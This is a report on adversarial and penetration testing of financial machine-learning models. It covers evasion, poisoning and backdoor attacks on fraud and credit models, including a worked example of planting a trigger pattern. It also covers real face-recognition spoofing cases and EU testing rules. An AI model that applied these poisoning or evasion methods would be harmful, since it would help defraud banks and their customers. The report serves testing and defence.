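# Adversarial and penetration testing of AI systems in finance

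## What are these attacks, and which financial systems do they threaten?

Banks, insurers and payment firms use machine-learning models to decide which payments to block, which loans to grant and which claims to pay. These models learn their rules from past records instead of following rules written by hand. Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to measure how it fails. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system and misuse it within agreed limits, and it also covers the accounts, servers and data feeds around the model.

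*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for attacks on fraud and credit models, reports that worldwide losses from card fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024. Models do most of the screening because fraud is so rare among payments that no firm could afford to have people check them all. A criminal who learns how to get past the model therefore avoids most of the screening.

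An attacker can alter the inputs to a trained model (an evasion attack), corrupt its training data (data poisoning), or plant hidden behaviour that a chosen signal later activates (a backdoor).

### A card-fraud model as an example

A fictional bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments. It trains a model on 100,000 past payments, 200 of which customers or investigators have confirmed as fraud. Each payment is a row of named fields, a format called tabular data. Some fields describe the payment, such as the amount, the hour and the type of merchant. The bank computes other fields from the card's history, such as the number of payments in the past 24 hours. The model turns each row into a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks every payment that scores above a threshold.

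The bank would probably choose gradient-boosted trees, which Zeng and colleagues describe as a common production choice for fraud detection. A decision tree puts a payment through a series of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €300? is the merchant abroad?) and outputs a number. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave. A neural network passes the payment's fields through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Lenders also use logistic regression, which converts a single weighted sum into a probability. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested it alongside two kinds of neural network on peer-to-peer loans.

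The choice of model affects how someone can attack it. A neural network's score changes smoothly, so anyone who holds its weights can compute a gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each field raises or lowers the score. A tree's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. This makes trees harder to test, and a failed attack can easily be mistaken for evidence that they are safe. Zeng and colleagues discount the results of their gradient attack on trees for this reason and judge the trees by attacks that need only the model's outputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that researchers have successfully attacked tree ensembles too.

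The bank also has to decide how to score its model. Fraud is so rare, a problem specialists call class imbalance, that accuracy barely separates a useful model from a useless one. Suppose the next 100,000 payments again contain 200 frauds. A model that approves everything is right 99.8% of the time but catches none of the fraud. A useful model might block 250 payments, 150 of them fraudulent, and it would be right 99.85% of the time.

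Precision and recall are better measures. Precision is the share of blocked payments that really were fraud (150 of 250, or 60%), and recall is the share of frauds that the model blocked (150 of 200, or 75%). Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and it runs from 0 to 1. A perfect model scores 1, while one that ranks payments at random scores about the share of fraud in the data, here 0.002.

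Random ranking gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, so a PR-AUC means little without that share. Zeng and colleagues' neural network scored 0.683 on unaltered records from a public set of card payments, of which 0.17% are fraud. It scored 0.308 on loans from the platform Lending Club, but about 20% of those loans defaulted, so random ranking would score roughly 0.20.

### Where the attacks enter

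The bank collects payment records, labels them as fraud or genuine, trains the model, checks it and releases it. The model then scores live payments, and the bank periodically retrains it on newer ones because customers' habits change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines common terms for attacks on this process in its taxonomy AI 100-2, reissued in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. Poisoning happens during training and evasion during deployment. A backdoor usually involves both stages, because attackers must plant it during training and later present the signal that triggers it.

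Evasion is the simplest to write down. Let x be a record, y its true label and f the model. The attacker looks for an altered record x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition is that the total change, by some measure of distance, stays below a limit ε. At the example bank, a thief with a stolen card tries to buy €900 of electronics at three in the morning, and the model blocks the payment. The thief then tries €240 at two in the afternoon, and the payment goes through. Changes can be far smaller. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, illustrates the idea with a fraud that passes once its amount rises from €100 to €101.

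The distance limit comes from research on images, where the aim was to fool a model without a person noticing, and it fits finance poorly. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but describes a different borrower. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a card thief has little need to keep changes small, because investigators look at only a few suspicious payments. The altered record does have to be valid, however. A payment with a negative amount, or a card that is part Visa and part Mastercard, may fool the model in a laboratory, but the bank's systems can reject it before the model scores it. An attack is feasible if the altered record is still valid financial data, whether or not the thief could actually change the fields involved.

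Data poisoning works on the training records. If A stands for the training procedure and D for the honest data, the bank means to produce f = A(D) and instead gets

f′ = A(D′), where the attacker controls m of the n records in D′.

The fraction m/n is the poisoning rate. Suppose a dishonest employee who handles disputes relabels 100 of the bank's 200 frauds as genuine. The poisoning rate is only 0.1%, but half of the confirmed frauds are now labelled as good behaviour. With data this unbalanced, a poisoning rate should always be reported with the share of the rare class that the attacker altered.

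A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary behaviour alone. Write T(x) for a record onto which the attacker has stamped a trigger, the pattern that activates the hidden behaviour, and y* for the decision the attacker wants. The corrupted model g then satisfies

g(T(x)) = y* for any x, while g(x) ≈ f(x) when the trigger is absent.

At the bank, a contractor who prepares the training data copies 100 known frauds, changes each copy to show a florist purchase between four and five in the morning for an amount ending in 37 cents, and labels the copies genuine. The model learns that this combination outweighs every sign of fraud. Months later, an accomplice uses stolen cards to make purchases that fit the pattern. The contractor had to choose details that the accomplice could control at the till, and a combination that honest customers would hardly ever produce.

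*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) lists two methods of attack besides tampering with data: changing the training code so that it inserts triggers automatically, and editing the finished model's parameters. A bank that buys a model from a supplier is exposed to both, even if it has never seen a tampered record.

The word "poisoning" causes some confusion because it covers different kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues treat backdoors as one form of it. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), from the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, defines a poisoning attack as intentional tampering with a model or its data that changes the model's decisions. A bank that reports it has "tested for poisoning" may have tried a few wrong labels or examined a supplier's model file.

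Retraining connects the two stages. If the thief's €240 payment goes through and the cardholder never reports it, the bank will label it as genuine and train the next model on it. Retraining also works against the thief, because a pattern that got past last month's model may fail against this month's.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can touch

A card thief who wants fraudulent payments approved is attempting what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. An attacker may instead want to make the model useless, which NIST calls an availability breakdown. At a bank, the attacker could cause the model to block so many honest customers that staff switch it off or customers leave. A competitor could want that outcome, or could want a rival's trading model to buy at a bad price. NIST's taxonomy has no separate category for attacks by competitors,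 and one would add little because competitors would use the same methods. The remaining goal in the taxonomy is privacy compromise, which includes copying a model by querying it. Attackers often make such a copy so they can study it at leisure and then attack the original.

Knowledge ranges between two extremes. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model. A black-box attack can only send inputs and see outputs. *FRAUDability* (2023), a study of which customers are most exposed to fraud, uses a compact notation for what lies between:

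θ = (D, X, f, w),

that is, the training data, the set of fields, the kind of algorithm and the trained parameters. Its attacker knows the kind of algorithm but has neither the bank's data nor its parameters, and so trains a substitute model on other data and practises on that. NIST calls such cases gray-box.

Experts disagree about how much knowledge a test should grant the attacker. Security engineers usually assume that secrets leak and that the attacker knows everything. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues assume the attacker knows less. They concede that a skilled criminal might well trick an employee into revealing the model's parameters, but argue that this could not happen often enough to threaten the whole system, and that the parameters change anyway. They split a payment into fields the thief controls (the amount), fields the thief knows but cannot change (the card number) and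 fields the thief cannot see (the card's spending history). Their reasoning suits thieves who use stolen cards in bulk, but it is weaker for an insider, who needs to copy the model only once.

Black-box attacks are also harder to carry out in payments than in most other fields. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that works, which is easy to manage against an online service open to anyone. But a card thief has to attempt a real payment for each query, which may get the card blocked, and learns only whether the payment was approved. That decision may not come from the model, because banks also run hand-written rules and a payment has to satisfy both.

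The taxonomy lists attackers' possible capabilities as control of the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs at the time of use, along with the ability to query the model. It also describes a "label limit", which applies to attackers who can supply training records but can't choose their labels. At the bank, a thief controls a few fields of their own payments and sees whether those payments pass. The disputes clerk controls labels. The contractor can write to the training set, and a software supplier may be able to change the training code or the model file.

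Outsiders can in principle poison the data too, by making payments that the bank will later learn from. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that this would work, because even many fraudsters acting together would struggle to add enough payments to matter among the huge number a live system handles. One of the four works at the payments company Worldline, which gives their judgement some operational grounding, but they give no measurements to support it. The judgement seems sound for an outsider whose payments are far outnumbered by 99,800 genuine ones, but it has little bearing on the clerk, who needs only the 200 fraudulent ones.

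### How the exposure differs between financial systems

Financial models differ in how much of each record an outsider writes.

| Model | What an outsider can set | What an outsider cannot easily set |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Amount, time, merchant | Card and terminal history, internal risk scores |
| Credit | Stated income, loan amount, purpose, term | Credit-bureau records, the lender's internal fields |
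| Insurance | Answers on the application, description of the loss, photographs, invoices | Past claims, policy terms |
| Money laundering | Amounts, timing, number of accounts, recipients | Sanctions lists, records at other banks |
| Trading | Own orders and cancellations, public rumours | Other traders' orders, the firm's own positions |

The entries for fraud and credit largely follow the threat models in Zeng et al. and Lunghi et al. The other three are inferred from how the businesses work and so far have less experimental support.

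An insurance claimant supplies most of the evidence in a claim, so the model depends heavily on what the insurer can check independently. Money launderers have more freedom than card thieves because they often control both ends of a transfer and can split a large sum into many small ones. They also get slower feedback, because a suspicious bank may file a report and leave the account open. Trading models are unusual in that anyone with a brokerage account can place an order and so change the market data that other firms' models use. These models usually produce a forecast rather than a yes-or-no decision, so an evasion succeeds when it moves the forecast far enough to make the other firm trade badly.

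A model is easy to attack only if it relies on fields that an attacker can edit. Zeng and colleagues let a simulated attacker change only the fields that a real one plausibly could. On Lending Club loans, the attack still flipped many decisions because the model relied on what borrowers report about themselves. On a public dataset of online card payments, the same restriction eliminated nearly all the successful attacks because the useful information was in fields that only the institution controls. Before simulating any attacks, a bank can check whether customers fill in the fields its own model relies on most.

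### Why ordinary validation is not enough

Serious lenders already validate their models by measuring accuracy on data that nobody has manipulated. The lender holds back some past payments, has the model score them and computes its precision, recall and PR-AUC. The NIST taxonomy doesn't cover ordinary inaccuracy, only failures that somebody causes on purpose.

In the earlier example, the model blocks 150 of 200 frauds, and validation ends after measuring this recall of 75%. An adversarial tester takes the 150 blocked frauds, changes the amount, hour and merchant of each within limits a thief could manage, and submits them again. If 60 now pass, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the decision the attacker wants, is 40%. If every thief did the same, recall would fall from the 75% measured in validation to 45%.

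An attack's success rate depends on which records the tester counts. If the tester had counted all 200 frauds, including the 50 that the model missed even without an attack, the success rate would have been 55% for the same model and attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that an attack's success rate and a model's accuracy under attack add up to 100% only when every attack starts from a record that the model had classified correctly.

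Validation catches some attacks. Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in the ordinary metrics, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, provided that the records the bank held back are clean. If the disputes clerk has relabelled frauds in those records too, the model may look fine. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the attacker designs it to leave results on honest data unchanged, and the held-back payments almost certainly don't include its trigger, a florist payment at 4:30 a.m. for an amount ending in 37 cents.

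Nor can an adversarial test replace validation. A model that blocks every payment would defeat every evasion attack, and no bank could use it.

Neither exercise examines the systems around the model. A thief with an administrator's password can raise the blocking threshold without changing the model. NIST assigns such break-ins to traditional cybersecurity, and penetration testers look for ways to carry them out. They also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads.

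## Have such attacks been seen outside the laboratory?

Criminals have fooled at least one face-recognition system in daily use, run by a Chinese tax authority, to issue fake invoices worth tens of millions of dollars. Banks check faces in much the same way when a customer opens an account on a phone. Attacks on the models that score payments, loans and claims are harder to document, because a fraud that gets past such a model looks like any other fraud that went undetected.

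### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

The case appears in ATLAS, the US research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Identity checks of this kind usually combine a face matcher, which compares the user's face with a stored photograph, and a liveness check, which asks the user to nod or blink so that nobody can pass by holding up a picture. The fraudsters bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market and manipulated the photographs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They made the faces nod, blink and open their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*.

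AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, describes the fraud, in which two people set up a shell company and, from 2018, sent invoices through the Shanghai tax system to supposed clients. In a camera hijack, the attacker feeds the app a prepared video in place of the camera's picture.

Published accounts differ on what the sum of money represents. The South China Morning Post gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. Biometric Update reports a similar sum, 500 million yuan, as what the pair allegedly netted, and AVID says they fraudulently collected $77 million. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) reports "losses of over $77 million". The value of an invoice is the amount written on it, and a forger may earn only a small part of that. The tax authority's loss would be whatever tax it failed to collect, which could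 be different again. The invoice value is the safest figure to repeat because it implies the least about what the pair earned or the tax authority lost.

The four accounts also appear to share one source, so they corroborate the case less than four independent reports would. Biometric Update relies on the South China Morning Post, which was reporting on an article in a Chinese newspaper, the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, and the two databases probably go back to the same article. There is enough evidence to treat the case as real, but its details rest on press reports.

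The fraud was an evasion attack, and AVID files it under "adversarial example". Researchers normally reserve that label for inputs altered by calculation to mislead a model, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the pair did this. The face matcher may have worked correctly, since it received a real person's face and matched it to that person. The liveness check failed, and the app wrongly treated the pictures it received as coming from a camera. A bank that tested only its face matcher would miss both weaknesses.

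### Demonstrations without a victim

ATLAS includes a demonstration of a similar attack on banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that a financial firm must make before it opens an account. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a red team (staff who play the attacker) at iProov, a biometrics firm, used widely available face-swap tools to put one person's face on another's. The team then used virtual camera software to inject the result into a mobile sign-up process. In a test environment, the team passed the liveness check and completed the verification.

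Nobody lost money in the demonstration. iProov sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can work with ordinary tools, but it doesn't show how often criminals try it at banks or how often they succeed.

Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) presented a study of 18 face-recognition kits for Android phones, *The Living Dead*, at the Black Hat security conference. App makers build these ready-made components into their own products, so a flaw in one kit can reach many apps. The researchers examined how the kits, the apps and the servers behind them exchange information, and their attacks did not use deepfakes. An attacker who can tamper with that exchange might not have to fool the face model. This too was a disclosure by researchers, with no reported victim.

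Catalogues such as ATLAS list demonstrations and crimes together, so a demonstration can easily be mistaken for a crime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases described as "real-world", most of them from ATLAS, and disputed that description. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have given a realistic attacker what they wanted.

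That criticism is fair when people use such cases to estimate how common attacks are. It is weaker when they use them to decide what to test, because criminals could also exploit a weakness that researchers find in a working product. A useful first question about any reported incident is who lost something and what evidence shows the loss.

### Do real attackers calculate their attacks?

Many laboratory attacks compute gradients. In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry published a position paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

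*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about models that detect intruders in network traffic, and gives three reasons. Outsiders do not have the model's parameters, the system is not built to answer their queries, and the fields in a traffic record depend on one another, so an attacker cannot alter one freely. The paper considers the most practical attack to be a blind one, in which the attacker makes some simple change to the input without knowing the model or being able to query it.

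Much of this applies to payments. The thief from the example bank who lowers the amount from €900 to €240 and shops in the afternoon is making a blind change, based on a rough idea of what looks normal. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concluded that adversarial examples are only one of the methods open to an attacker. A criminal may find it easier to persuade a customer to make the payment, or to steal an employee's password, than to study a fraud score.

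Those who defend the laboratory attacks can reply that gradients only save effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacked a working malware detector by using gradients to choose which positions in a file to change, then trying many candidate changes and keeping the best. The paper accepts that a criminal might not compute gradients, but assumes that such a person could follow the same steps with fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping whichever work best. It does not demonstrate this equivalence, and it finds that gradients are good at picking out the positions that matter, so a random search would probably need more attempts.

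Whether an attack on a payment system is practical may depend on how many attempts it takes, since the attacker risks losing a card with each one. A thief with three stolen cards would soon run out, but a gang with thousands could make a few attempts on each and combine what it learned from the approvals and refusals.

The sceptics' evidence also has a gap in finance, where a fraud investigator who sees a payment of €240 cannot tell whether the thief guessed the amount or computed it. Probing is just as ambiguous, since a run of small payments on stolen cards could be a search for the model's threshold or a check that the cards still work. The failure to identify attackers who compute gradients is therefore weak evidence that none exist. The sceptics' better argument is that few people will do mathematics to get past a model when guessing is enough.

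Both sides draw on experience with network intrusion and malicious software, so their arguments don't settle the question for banks. The sceptics are probably right about most card thieves, but less likely to be right about an insider who has a copy of the model.

### Would anyone notice a poisoned model?

The incidents described so far are all attacks on finished systems. Poisoning and backdoors are harder to observe from outside, and a shortage of published cases could mean that they are rare or that they go undetected or unreported.

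Such attacks are probably rare, because the attacker needs privileged access and then has to wait until the bank trains or installs the new model. Someone with that much access can often steal in a simpler way. The disputes clerk at the example bank could approve false refunds to a friend and have the money the same week.

There are equally good reasons to expect no public reports even if such attacks have happened. The example bank's model already missed 50 of 200 frauds before anyone attacked it, and ten more missed because of a trigger would hardly stand out. Someone at the bank would have to notice a pattern in the missed frauds, trace it to the training data and rule out an honest labelling mistake. The bank would then have to publish the result, which would embarrass it and might tell other criminals what to try.

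A survey of British firms gives some idea of how well placed they are to notice such attacks. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Taking part was voluntary, and firms could respond until 31 July, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed between the two surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and they describe only those firms.

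Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those they considered highly material to their business. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from suppliers. Legal 500 notes that for the highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A contract will not help a bank find a backdoor in a supplier's model, though it may help the bank recover its losses afterward.

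In a voluntary survey on AI, firms commonly reported human approval and a review before deployment, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common, according to Lewis Silkin. A firm that checks mainly before release is unlikely to notice when someone later uses a backdoor. Firms that volunteer for such a survey may also be more attentive than those that do not, so monitoring across the sector may be weaker still.

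Model files from public repositories raise a similar difficulty, usually without a supplier to hold responsible. A malicious file in a repository is evidence that somebody tried to spread it, but it is evidence of an attack on finance only if a financial firm loaded it. Some of these files run harmful code on the computer that opens them, which is an ordinary break-in and leaves no backdoor in any model.

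Supervisors are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities for a report published in April 2026. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on how far the industry had adopted AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Without that data, authorities would struggle to count attacks on the AI systems that firms use.

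Poisoning by outsiders is probably rare, because they have little influence over the training data. A lack of reports doesn't show that poisoning by insiders and suppliers is also rare, because firms' monitoring is too patchy.

### What firms fear, and AI used to hack banks

The Cambridge survey also found that half of the financial firms treated "adversarial AI" as a priority, compared with 57% of the authorities and only 35% of the vendors, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*. The vendors' lower figure is a concern for banks that depend on their assurances. But "adversarial AI" can mean either attacks on an AI system or attacks carried out with one, and Cambridge Network discusses the finding alongside the hacking ability of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. Some respondents may well have been thinking of attacks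 carried out with Mythos rather than attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a credit model.

News about banks and AI in 2026 was mostly about AI as a hacking tool. In May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA jointly warned that the most advanced models were already better at hacking than a skilled human, as well as faster and cheaper, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that these advances had increased the risks to financial stability. In the survey published that October, 80% of respondents expected the hacking abilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their own risks within two years, according to Lewis Silkin.

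*Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that attackers have used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in recent live incidents. Attackers use AI to turn newly published software fixes into working exploits within hours, and agents then look for organisations that have not installed the fix. Once inside, the agents collect passwords and keys from code repositories and file stores. These attacks target ordinary software, so they are not evidence that anyone has fooled a bank's own models. The firm's account is first-hand, but it names no victims, and law firms sell advice on such incidents.

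Surveys contain much more about these fears than about testing. Lewis Silkin's summary of the UK survey mentions tests for data leakage, which firms reported less often than checks before release, but it gives no figure for adversarial testing of any kind. A firm could therefore have a written AI policy, as 94% of respondents did, without ever having attacked one of its own models.

A break-in can also give criminals a way to attack a bank's AI models. The bank is likely to keep its training code, data and finished models in its code repositories and file stores. An intruder who reaches these could copy the fraud model and study it offline, or alter the records used to train the next version. If AI makes break-ins easier, it becomes more reasonable to assume that attackers have full knowledge of the model, even criminals who could never have obtained it from an employee.

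## What do financial supervisors ask firms to test?

Financial supervisors seldom require a firm to attack its own AI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires banks, insurers and payment firms to test the computer systems behind their important services, but leaves most of the choice of tests to the firm. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, has suggested tests that suit AI but has not made them compulsory.

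Official texts on testing differ in legal weight, from duties to expectations to optional advice. A duty is a legal rule, and a firm that breaks it can face penalties. An expectation describes what a supervisor wants to see, so a firm that does something else should be ready to explain why.

### BaFin's guidance on AI

BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a guide to the technology risks of AI in financial firms, is dated 18 December 2025. It lists four measures that "can make sense", depending on how critical the system is:

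- simulated attacks on the AI system, such as data poisoning and evasion
- adversarial penetration tests that imitate attacks specific to AI, for example in coordination with the cloud provider
- stress tests, for example with heavily altered data or an excessive load
- for systems that the firm did not develop, involving the manufacturer in the tests and, where appropriate, obtaining evidence that it ran them

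The example bank's fraud model would probably count as critical because it decides which payments go through, but a chatbot that explains card fees would not. BaFin similarly distinguishes AI built into critical functions from self-service assistants that people fully supervise and that play no part in decisions.

BaFin, which drew partly on conversations with financial firms, says these approaches have proved suitable for meeting DORA's aims, but it reports no test results. It doesn't specify what poisoning rate to simulate, what attack success rate a model must stay below, or how much knowledge to give the attacker. A bank could therefore follow the suggestion either by changing a few payment amounts at random or by giving a skilled team a full copy of its model.

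BaFin warns that backdoors can enter a model unnoticed during training. It separately links wrong decisions to adversarial attacks or unauthorised access while the model is in use. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* merges the two points and attributes wrong decisions to backdoors and insecure deployment. The distinction matters because a bank has a chance to stop a backdoor both during training and while the model is in use.

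BaFin lists several precautions that firms have found helpful at the training stage: using training data from trustworthy sources, checking software libraries for known weaknesses, recording each version of the training process, and running security analyses to find hidden manipulation in the model or its data. The security analyses are by far the hardest of these, and BaFin does not name a method for them.

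In its guide, BaFin treats an AI system as a combination of hardware and software, with the model as one piece of software. The guide leaves out the model's mathematical method, data and validation, even though an evasion attack exploits what the model has learned from its data. A security team that reads the guide as a document about computer systems may never involve the people who built the fraud model, who know best which fields it relies on.

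BaFin considers generative AI harder to test than single-purpose software because a language model has so many possible uses. A supplier may also change the model without telling the bank, and earlier test results would then be for a model the bank no longer uses. In a case study of a writing assistant for employees, BaFin suggests regular penetration tests and red-teaming of the model, though it describes all the measures in the case study as examples.

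### Is the guidance binding?

BaFin describes the guide as non-mandatory help. It says the guide is not a binding interpretation of DORA and does not define supervisory expectations.

Several accounts make BaFin's guide on ICT risks in AI sound stricter than it is. QA Financial's headline says Europe's testing rules are tightening, and its article claims that BaFin pointed to "the need for" adversarial testing, although it also reports that the guide is non-mandatory. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) has "Expectations" in its title, a word that BaFin rejects. Baker Tilly's *ICT risks when using AI* reads the guide as a signal that "the era of unregulated experimentation is over", but DORA had already applied for eleven months when the guide came out. GRC Report's *BaFin Issues New Guidance on ICT Risks in the Use of AI* describes it more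 accurately as "DORA Alignment, Not New Rules".

Jones Day has a point when it writes that firms must embed AI systems in their existing testing frameworks, because an AI system is also an information and communication technology (ICT) system. DORA's testing duties would cover it even if BaFin had published nothing. BaFin itself uses "must" where it restates the law. For example, it writes that firms must protect AI systems in operation against threats such as adversarial attacks and model poisoning, a duty it derives from Article 9 of DORA.

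The law therefore requires the protection, but it does not require banks to test it by simulating attacks. A bank that never simulates an attack still needs other evidence that its protection is adequate, and it is hard to think of better evidence than a simulated attack for a model that criminals try to fool every day.

Advice from a large supervisor can also become more influential over time. In QA Financial, Marina Marusenko, a risk manager at the Dutch bank ING, urged firms outside Germany to read the guide because supervisors' ideas tend to spread to other countries faster than most institutions prepare for.

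### What DORA requires of every firm

Article 24 of the European Union regulation requires financial firms to run a programme of resilience tests, with a lighter regime for microenterprises. Each firm must choose its tests according to risk, including any specific risks to which it "is or might be exposed". The testers must be independent, but they can be the firm's own employees if it gives them enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest. The firm must rank and fix every problem they find. At least once a year, it must run appropriate tests on all ICT systems that support critical or important functions.

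Article 25 gives examples of appropriate tests:

- vulnerability scans, network security assessments and penetration tests
- reviews of source code where feasible, and analyses of open-source software
- scenario-based, performance, compatibility and end-to-end tests
- gap analyses, questionnaires and physical security reviews

None of these tests is specific to AI. A firm does not have to run them all, according to *Digital operational resilience testing*, a page of non-binding answers from the FMA, the Austrian supervisor. The FMA ties the depth and frequency of testing to factors such as the firm's size, risk profile and use of cloud services. It recommends no particular standard because DORA names none, but it wants to see a plan, a defined scope, detailed results and proof that the firm has fixed the weaknesses.

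If the example bank scans the server that runs its fraud model, reviews the code and hires a penetration tester to try the staff login page every year, and fixes what it finds, it could reasonably argue that it has met Articles 24 and 25, even though nobody has tried to get a fraudulent payment past the model. A supervisor could answer that a fraud model is exposed to the specific risk of evasion, and that a programme without any test for it is not appropriate. The wording supports both readings, so the outcome depends largely on how closely the supervisor looks.

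Article 16 of the European Union's technical standard on ICT risk management, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, requires a firm to test and approve every ICT system before use and again after maintenance, in proportion to how critical the system is. The tests must check that a new system can perform as intended. The firm must also have measures against "intentional manipulation" of its systems during development, maintenance and deployment, which is the closest the article comes to covering poisoning and backdoors.

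It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as maintenance. BaFin treats the model as software and cites retraining as an example of a change firms should consider when assessing a cloud provider. On that view, the example bank would have to test its fraud model after each retraining. A bank that retrains weekly would need to automate most of this testing and would probably keep its more demanding attacks for major changes.

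For outside software, the article also requires the firm to analyse and test proprietary packages before using them, and to do the same with suppliers' and open-source code where feasible. These checks could catch a malicious program hidden in a model file. They are unlikely to catch a backdoor that the model learned from its training data, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters and the code can be clean.

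Under another of its rules, a bank may normally store production data outside the live system only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. Exceptions need approval and last for a limited time, so testers who want realistic payment records for a simulated attack have to settle before they start whether they need one. The article also covers systems that users build outside the IT department, such as a model that a fraud team trains itself.

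### When threat-led testing applies

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a much larger exercise, in which testers imitate real attackers on a firm's live systems. Article 26 of DORA requires one at least every three years, but only from firms that the authorities select. They consider the firm's importance to the financial sector, the threat its failure could pose to financial stability, and its technology risks. An authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. Microenterprises and certain firms under DORA's simplified risk rules are exempt. According to the FMA, selected firms must generally complete a test between 17 January 2025 and 16 January 2028.

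The firm proposes which of its critical or important functions to include, and the authorities validate the scope. Banks that the European Central Bank classifies as significant may use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must use external testers for every third test. Afterwards, the firm submits a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them, and the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements. The attestation does not certify that the firm's systems are secure.

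BaFin's guide on AI does not cover threat-led penetration testing (TLPT). DORA would allow such a test to include a fraud model that supports a critical function, because the scope extends to all underlying systems and technologies, but Articles 26 and 27 do not require it. Testers must have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming, but not experience with machine learning. A team could reach the bank's payment system, prove that it had control and finish the test without considering how the fraud model makes its decisions.

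Live testing also suits some attacks better than others. A tester can send a few disguised payments through a working system and cancel them afterwards. But poisoning the real training data could damage the model that protects customers, and DORA requires the firm to control that risk. A bank would do better to simulate poisoning on a copy.

### What the EU AI Act adds for credit and insurance

Unlike DORA, the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, directly addresses attacks on models. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

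Article 15(5) requires resilience but does not prescribe a test. Article 9 of the same law does require testing of high-risk systems before they enter use, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. Together, the two articles make it difficult to argue that a credit model complies if nobody has tested it against attacks. The thresholds are chosen by the provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. For credit and insurance systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the tests before the system is used.

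In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance for individuals. It does not cover models that price car insurance or score loans to companies.

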